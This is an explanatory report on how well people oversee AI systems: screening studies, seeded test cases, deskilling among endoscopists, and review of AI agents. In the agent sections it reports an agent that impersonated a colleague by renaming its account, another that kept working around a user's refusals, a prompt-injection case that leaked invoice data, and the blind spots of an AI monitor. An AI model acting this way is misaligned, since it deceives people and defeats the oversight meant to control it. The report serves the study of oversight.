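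Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and people with AI performed. Because the experiments used different scales, the team expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

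| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | 0.46 better |
| AI better than person | 0.54 worse |
| Choosing between set options | 0.27 worse |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 better, which could be chance |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. The bird and hotel review results fit that explanation, though the experiments didn't test it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average.

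The comparison puts combinations at a disadvantage because it picks the better of the person and the AI after the results are in. An organisation has to choose between them beforehand, and may choose wrongly. Even if the person, the AI and their combination are all equally good, either the person or the AI will usually score a little higher by chance, making the combination seem worse. This exaggerates the average loss, most of all in small experiments.

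Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers may not have studied the arrangements that organisations use. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one system. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, for example, one radiologist working with AI found more cancers than either two radiologists or the AI alone.

A newer analysis by the same researchers covers generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (by 0.35).

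Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for the second figure, because the rest had no result for the AI alone and so can't show whether adding a person improved on it. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This supports giving them separate jobs, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, so the older figures probably apply better to kiosk cameras and scan-reading software.

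### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can't calculate the catch rate from ordinary records, because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. It can instead estimate the rate by placing *seeded cases*, which have known answers, among real work. Airports have done this for many years. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes software that adds pictures of guns and explosives to X-ray images of carry-on bags to test whether officers notice them. Real bombs are so rare that most officers would otherwise never be tested on one.

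Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, and the usual margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) = 0.083**

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82% or as high as 98%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The margin is wider for weaker reviewers, at about 14 points either way for one who catches 20 of 50 errors. In the example with the 5% AI error rate, that range of catch rates gives a final error rate between 4.2% and 5.6%, so 50 cases are too few to tell whether the reviewer is reducing errors or adding to them.

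For this reason, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until there are enough to analyse, using a large library of images that represent what officers need to find, and adjusting for how hard each image is. Without that adjustment, an officer who happens to get cluttered bags will look worse than a colleague who gets tidy ones.

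Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, offers a ratio that can check for this:

**ρ = share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses**

The ratio ρ is the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's errors divided by their miss rate on planted errors. If the reviewer misses 30% of the AI's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, ρ is 3, and the seeded test would give a catch rate of 90% when the true rate is 70%. A ratio of 1 means the AI's errors are as hard for the reviewer to catch as the planted ones.

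Ghanem's article reports no experiment, but the lung pathology study gives a rough idea of how much human and AI errors overlap. Unaided pathologists were nearly four times as likely to err on readings the AI got wrong as on readings in general. The best seeded cases are therefore real mistakes by the same AI that were discovered later, such as a cancer diagnosed a year after the software cleared the scan. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes, since a new version may make different mistakes.

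Auditing real overrides is an easier way to measure wrongful overrides than planting cases. The reviewer in the first example overrides only 39 of 1,000 cases, so an expert can re-examine all 39 and find the 19 that were wrong. Planting isn't practical because estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 planted cases that the AI got right.

### Overrides, review times and first judgements

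Most systems already record when a reviewer overrides them. Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the AI's known error rate. A reviewer who has handled hundreds of cases from a system with a 5% error rate and never overridden it isn't reviewing. The override rate also limits the catch rate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrides 1%, the reviewer can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors.

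An override rate similar to the AI's error rate is only weak evidence that the reviewer is catching errors. The reviewer in the first example overrides 3.9% of cases, close to the 5% error rate, but almost half of those overrides are wrong. The comparison also requires a current error rate, so the organisation needs experts to check a random sample of all cases, including those the reviewer approved.

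Review times are also easy to collect. Ghanem compares the median time with the time available for each decision, but a median can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who clicks through a third of the cases in two seconds each and spends a minute on each of the others has a median of one minute. It is more useful to count the approvals that came too fast for anyone to have looked at the case.

Review time alone doesn't show how careful a review is. Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study spent less time on scans the AI had tagged normal, which could reflect good use of their time or too much trust in the tag. Inserting scans with known cancers among those tagged normal, and checking how many the radiologists catch, would help show which.

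The most informative record is the judgement a reviewer enters before seeing the AI's answer. Once the organisation knows the correct answer, it can compare how the reviewer did alone, how the AI did alone, and how the reviewer did with the AI's help, all on the same case. It can also see whether each changed judgement went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In the lung pathology study, AI help corrected far more diagnoses than it made wrong.

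Ghanem would also track how often these first judgements disagree with the AI. If reviewers disagree much less often than the AI is wrong, they may be making the same mistakes as the AI, or they may have found a way to see its answer before making their own judgement.

However, asking for a first judgement changes the final one. The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed. A department that normally shows the AI's results from the start could therefore measure unaided skill by asking for first judgements on a random sample of cases. To measure the review itself, it could use seeded cases in the normal display.

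### Running the tests in a hospital and a shop

What a test needs to show depends on what the reviewer is for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three levels of effective oversight, in order of difficulty:

- **Handover:** the person can take over when the AI fails.
- **Error detection:** the person notices wrong outputs and decides whether to override them.
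- **Synergy:** the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

A radiology department can test whether radiologists are able to take over from the AI by having them read scans without it. It can test whether they catch the AI's errors by including cases where the AI's answer is known to be wrong. To test whether radiologists and the AI do better together than either does alone, it can compare the accuracy of radiologists alone, the AI alone, and the two combined.

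A breast screening department could make test cases from old mammograms, including some with cancers the AI missed. Each radiologist would get one test case a week in the ordinary worklist, with the AI's original output. Radiologists would know that the department runs tests, but not which scans are tests. The software would have to keep the radiologist's report on a test case out of patients' records, then show the radiologist the correct answer straight away.

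With ten radiologists, this gives about 500 seeded cases a year, which cost $6,000 at $12 per reading. If the team catches 90% of the errors, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the team and 8 for each radiologist. The results can show whether the department's review works, but they are a weak basis for ranking colleagues.

The tests also change the work they measure. A radiologist who reads 500 scans a week will see about three women with cancer. If the AI misses a tenth of cancers, the radiologist will see one it missed about once every three weeks. Adding one test case a week makes such misses more than four times as common, which probably keeps radiologists more alert. A department that tests for a month and then stops can't assume that the catch rate will stay as high.

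Someone also has to act on the results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time* oversight of single outputs, *systemic* oversight of patterns across many cases, and *compliance* oversight of legal and contractual duties. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a radiologist corrects the report for one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The radiologist reading a patient's scan can't see that the team's catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60%, and the committee meets too late to help that patient.

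Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave it to the other. The exercise was on paper, so it can't show whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

A shop can't rerun an old purchase through the kiosk, so an employee has to pose as a customer. The tester bags one unscanned item, then records separately whether the kiosk raised an alert, whether the attendant came, and whether the attendant found the item. The manager can then see whether to fix the detector, the staffing or the attendant's check. Other testers scan everything correctly but rest a handbag on the scale, to see whether attendants charge or accuse an honest customer.

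At five minutes each, 50 tests take about four hours. The shop should run half of them in its busiest hour, when attendants are most likely to clear alerts without looking. With 25 tests in each half, the margin of error at a 90% catch rate is 12 points. That is enough to detect a drop to 50% when the shop is busy, but not a drop to 80%.

For more cases, a manager could replay camera footage of 200 alerts that attendants had cleared and ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to judge each one. The manager could also have attendants check random baskets without telling them whether the kiosk flagged anything, so that their judgement doesn't depend on the alert.

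A chain that uses facial recognition, such as Sainsbury's, could test its staff with volunteers. Staff would receive an alert about a volunteer in the shop and point out the matching person to a supervisor, who would end the exercise before anyone approached a customer. Repeating the exercise in a few dozen branches would let the chain estimate how often staff pick the wrong shopper.

### Watching for rare errors

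Good results don't last if reviewers lose their attention or skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that automation leaves the operator to monitor whether the system is working and, if it isn't, to call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding of it to work out what went wrong. People develop that understanding by running the process and seeing the results, which is the work that automation removes.

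Monitoring is also hard because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Experiments from around 1950 on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare, showed this. Bainbridge refers to them in a passage quoted by *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, and concludes that nobody can watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

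The half-hour limit fits some reviewers better than others. An attendant in an empty shop is in much the same position as the people in those experiments, while an attendant with nine busy kiosks has too much to watch. A radiologist reading one scan after another is always busy, but the AI's mistakes are still very rare. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of those cancers, a radiologist who reads one scan a minute will come across a missed cancer about every 28 hours of reading.

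Regular breaks can help with tiredness, but reviewers will still rarely see an error. Adding test cases with known errors makes errors more frequent and lets reviewers find out quickly whether they caught them, whereas they may not learn for years that they missed a real cancer. Ghanem cites research in which people stopped checking automation that was always reliable, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied.

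### What happened when endoscopists switched the AI off

The best-known evidence that AI can erode medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

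In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI marked possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists worked with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

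| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution. In earlier trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points, so if only the endoscopists' unaided skill had changed, the rate with AI should have stayed above 28.4%. It was lower, although that difference could be due to chance. The figures also fit two other explanations. Something else may have reduced detection on all days, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their endoscopists had also become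 worse without it.

Workload is an obvious possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The later patients may therefore have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

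Osmani also doubts that people with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The result for a patient examined on a day without AI is the same either way, but a manager can correct a habit much faster than rebuild a skill.

About two-thirds of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped by 15 points. The rate among the 14 men dropped by 3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women had started with a much higher rate than the men, and unusually high rates tend to drop back with or without AI. The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, but there were too few of these to rule out a sizeable change.

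In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating". The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

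| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed clearly from its rate before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced group's results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

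The two studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. That would be of little help to a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because if the software failed one day, its endoscopists would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

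Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, argue that endoscopists may move their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Hospitals should therefore audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off.

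Radiologists need to be able to read scans unaided even if the software never breaks down, because when the AI fails to mark a cancer, nothing on the screen shows them where to look. If that skill declines, they will catch fewer of the cancers the AI misses, though their results on scans it marks correctly may stay just as good.

### Teaching radiologists to read without AI

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced radiologists risk losing. Trainees learn by committing to an answer and finding out whether it was right. If the AI marks the suspicious spot first, the trainee only has to decide whether to agree. In a letter printed next to the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when they had AI. They worry that people start looking for the AI's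 marks instead of growths, and that trainees won't learn to search as experts do.

The limited evidence from colonoscopy doesn't support this so far. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists performed no worse after using AI, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and they gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, though, so one talented trainee could account for the difference.

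Colonoscopy may also be easier to learn than mammography because feedback comes sooner. An endoscopist can remove a growth and have a laboratory confirm what it was within days. A trainee radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out until the patient develops symptoms, perhaps after the trainee has moved to another hospital.

Archived scans can speed up training. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a trainee would have to read almost 17,000 live mammograms to see 100 cancers. A department could instead put 100 cancers into a set of 500 old scans with known outcomes. The trainee would read each scan, record an answer, see the AI's result and then learn the actual outcome. Trainees would also need some sets with a realistic share of cancers, because those who practise only on sets where one in five women has cancer will probably recall too many healthy women.

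Triage creates another problem for training. If the AI clears the scans that look most normal, trainees see fewer of the ordinary variations in healthy breasts and may find it harder to recognise what is unusual. A department could still give trainees an unsorted batch of scans each week, and require them to reach a set standard without AI before they use it in live work.

Qualified radiologists also need practice reading without AI, but switching it off for real patients could mean missing cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI than without it. A department can avoid this risk by having the radiologist read each scan first and then showing the AI's result before the report goes out. The radiologist gets practice while the patient still benefits from the AI, and the department gets a record of unaided performance.

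None of these studies shows how much practice is enough. A department could start with one unaided session a month and add more if performance falls, but it would need many readings to detect a fall. If each test included 50 cancers, an apparent drop in one radiologist's unaided sensitivity from 80% to 70% could be due to chance. If ten radiologists each took the same tests and their average fell by that much, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the department would have good reason to schedule more practice for everyone.

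## Reviewing AI agents that take many actions

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out tasks with software tools such as a web browser or an email account. It may take hundreds of actions before it produces an answer for a person to check, whereas a radiologist checks one answer about one patient.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions in 22 minutes, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

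A reviewer overseeing this agent would have to spot those two actions among 96 others, with a new action arriving every 13 seconds. Restarting the agent wouldn't undo either of the two. On harder tasks, the reviewer may also lack the expertise to judge the work, however much time they have.

A designer can ask a person to approve every action, approve only the risky ones, watch and interrupt, or review the finished work.

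### Approving every action

An agent that needs permission for each action has a person in the loop in the strictest sense, like a radiology department where every report needs a signature. But a radiologist sees the whole image before signing, while a person approving an agent's action is usually asked about one step of a long task. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

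Approving everything also takes too long. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median was 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt, and 33.2 seconds with a screen that also explained how the request had come about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. For an agent that works at the pace of the one in the chat example, each hour of work would need this much approval:

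| Actions that need approval | Approvals | Time with a plain prompt | Time with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 267 | 73 minutes | 148 minutes |
| Irreversible ones only | 2 | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |

Approving everything takes longer than the agent's own work, even with the plain prompt. Approving only irreversible actions takes about a minute an hour, so one person could oversee 25 such agents and still be free half the time. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is rough because an AI model estimated it by looking at actions one at a time, and about half of those actions came from software engineering. In the chat example, 2% of the actions had outside effects, and approving those with the explanation would take about three minutes an hour.

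People who face hundreds of prompts stop reading them closely, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the pace in the table, an agent would produce 50 prompts in 11 minutes.

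The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative it compared them with. Hossain and colleagues found a much higher catch rate, with people who saw a plain prompt refusing 45% of unsafe requests. But half of the requests in that study were unsafe, and each person made only 12 decisions. Real agents ask for approval far more often, and their requests are rarely dangerous, so the lower figure is probably closer to what happens in practice.

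Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports involved both.

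### Approving only risky actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A kiosk does something similar when it lets a customer buy bread but calls the attendant for wine.

Deciding what needs human review is easier at a self-checkout kiosk, because the barcode identifies a bottle of wine. An agent's command may not show what it will do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain anything.

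Even an accurate description of the action may leave out why it is dangerous. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, but the danger comes from what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

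Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
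| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Organising it may have helped too, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of these screens. If a designer reduces the number of prompts, reviewers can have time for the fullest screen, which takes 17 seconds longer than the plain one.

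Somebody also has to decide which actions need approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three methods among 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and the third wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

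People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for the AI reviewer. Their agent carried out 148 of its 245 unrequested actions, and they had personally approved 133 of those 148. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably shorter.

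People did at least as well as the AI reviewer in this study, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. Eighteen decisions may be too few for fatigue to set in, and most people can judge a purchase more easily than a line of code.

### Letting a second AI check the actions

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have used *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that simple rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and the second model checks the rest. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

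Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its experiment. The company's figures are enough to work out how often the two reviewers agreed:

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but also requiring their approval would have stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 that auto mode let through. As with radiologists and their software, the cases that one reviewer misses tend to be hard for the other too.

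A reviewer that blocked everything would get a perfect score on this test, but in a separate test an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic found that in most of these cases the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

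These misses suggest that people's time is better spent clarifying what they want than checking every command. Users are poor at spotting one dangerous command among hundreds, but they know what they meant by "tidy up". A question such as "Did you want to overwrite the shared history?" draws on context that only the user has. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

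In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe but wants more independent evidence that auto mode does. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package disguised as a routine step in running a project's tests. The reviewing model seems unlikely to recognise it, and a user who reads only the command would probably miss it too. Willison prefers to keep data and tools that could cause harm out of the agent's reach.

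Another way to reduce prompts is to have the user approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans. Early review also makes sense because, in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through. But a plan can't cover everything the agent will decide along the way, so risky actions still need their own check.

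### Watching and interrupting

Many experienced users put themselves on the loop. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among those who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

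Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively. That may be partly true, but users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of these figures measures how many errors the users missed.

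Other evidence suggests that people don't watch agents very closely. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

A self-checkout attendant can look away because the kiosk raises an alert and freezes when something seems wrong. Agents can also stop and ask, and Anthropic found that Claude Code does so more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones. But an agent that has misunderstood the situation may not ask, whereas a kiosk's scale works regardless of what the customer believes. Wang and colleagues found that an agent or tool had flagged a problem in only 31% of the failed runs, and none of the responses fixed it.

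Visible signs of trouble also come late. The typical gap between an error and its visible result was 67% of the run, so in an hour-long task, an error might enter after 11 minutes and stay hidden for another 40. If the agent has emailed a customer in the meantime, interrupting it won't undo that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who arrives after the important change, or who gets the wrong evidence, isn't a meaningful control. These timings come from an AI model's analysis of failed runs only, so they may not hold for agents in general.

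Stopping an agent can also be harder than stopping a kiosk, which stays frozen, because an agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. An interrupt button therefore has to cut off the agent's access to its tools, because a message asking it to stop may not be enough.

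### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing the result takes much less time than following every step, and it suits work that has no effect until someone accepts it, such as a report or a code change. The closest comparison is a second radiologist checking a colleague's reading, except that the second radiologist has the same image as the first, while an agent's reviewer often has only the result and the agent's record of how it was produced.

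Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of review on 36 people who used a coding agent for six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. They hadn't been idle. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking of their own, but often the wrong kind:

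| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted check. The biggest drop was between the number of participants who did general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, and the number who checked what could go wrong in that particular task. Software could help by listing the requirements that no test has covered.

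The success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did. This supports giving reviewers quick feedback from seeded cases, although practice may explain some of the rise. Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second group had only six people. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

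A better record of an agent's work doesn't necessarily lead to better reviews. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses the web, with 12 participants in each.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

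The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so some may have been easier. Still, the flowchart may have contributed, because it makes the agent's process look tidy, and people who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had looked reasonable.

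The researchers built the list into a new display for the third study. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than before. A designer who measured only speed and confidence would have considered the display a success. With 12 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

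### How much finished work people need to review

A reviewer doesn't have to check every finished task if the agent can identify the doubtful ones, much as mammography software sorts scans by risk. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers above a confidence threshold were accepted, and the rest went to a person.

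The researchers chose each threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. They wanted strong statistical evidence that at least 76% of the final answers would be right.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Final accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but Claude Sonnet 5 was better at identifying its likely errors. It needed a quarter less review and still had the better final result. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would miss this. Another system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used just five confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked for it sent every case to a person.

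Nobody measured the reviewers, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. For Claude Sonnet 5 the final accuracy is then:

**70.4% accepted × 84% right + 29.6% reviewed × 90% right ≈ 86%**

The conclusion still holds if reviewers are somewhat less accurate than the assumed 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 would meet the target with reviewers who are right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need about 80%. But reviewers get the cases the AI found difficult, and they may find them difficult too. The target is also low for medicine. If it were 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of the cases with every system, and no threshold could raise the final accuracy above the reviewers' 90%.

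### When the work is beyond the reviewer

In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference, and the less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. If agents become better than the best human experts, every reviewer will be checking work by an agent more skilled than they are, as the beginners were.

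One view is that AI help will let people review such work anyway, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. In one of the coding tasks, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A reviewer could catch this without reading any code by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. An AI assistant could suggest tests like this.

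It could also find evidence that a person wouldn't have time to look for. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs the record already contained something that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those no agent had acted on it. The better approval screens in Hossain and colleagues' study similarly showed people facts from earlier in the task.

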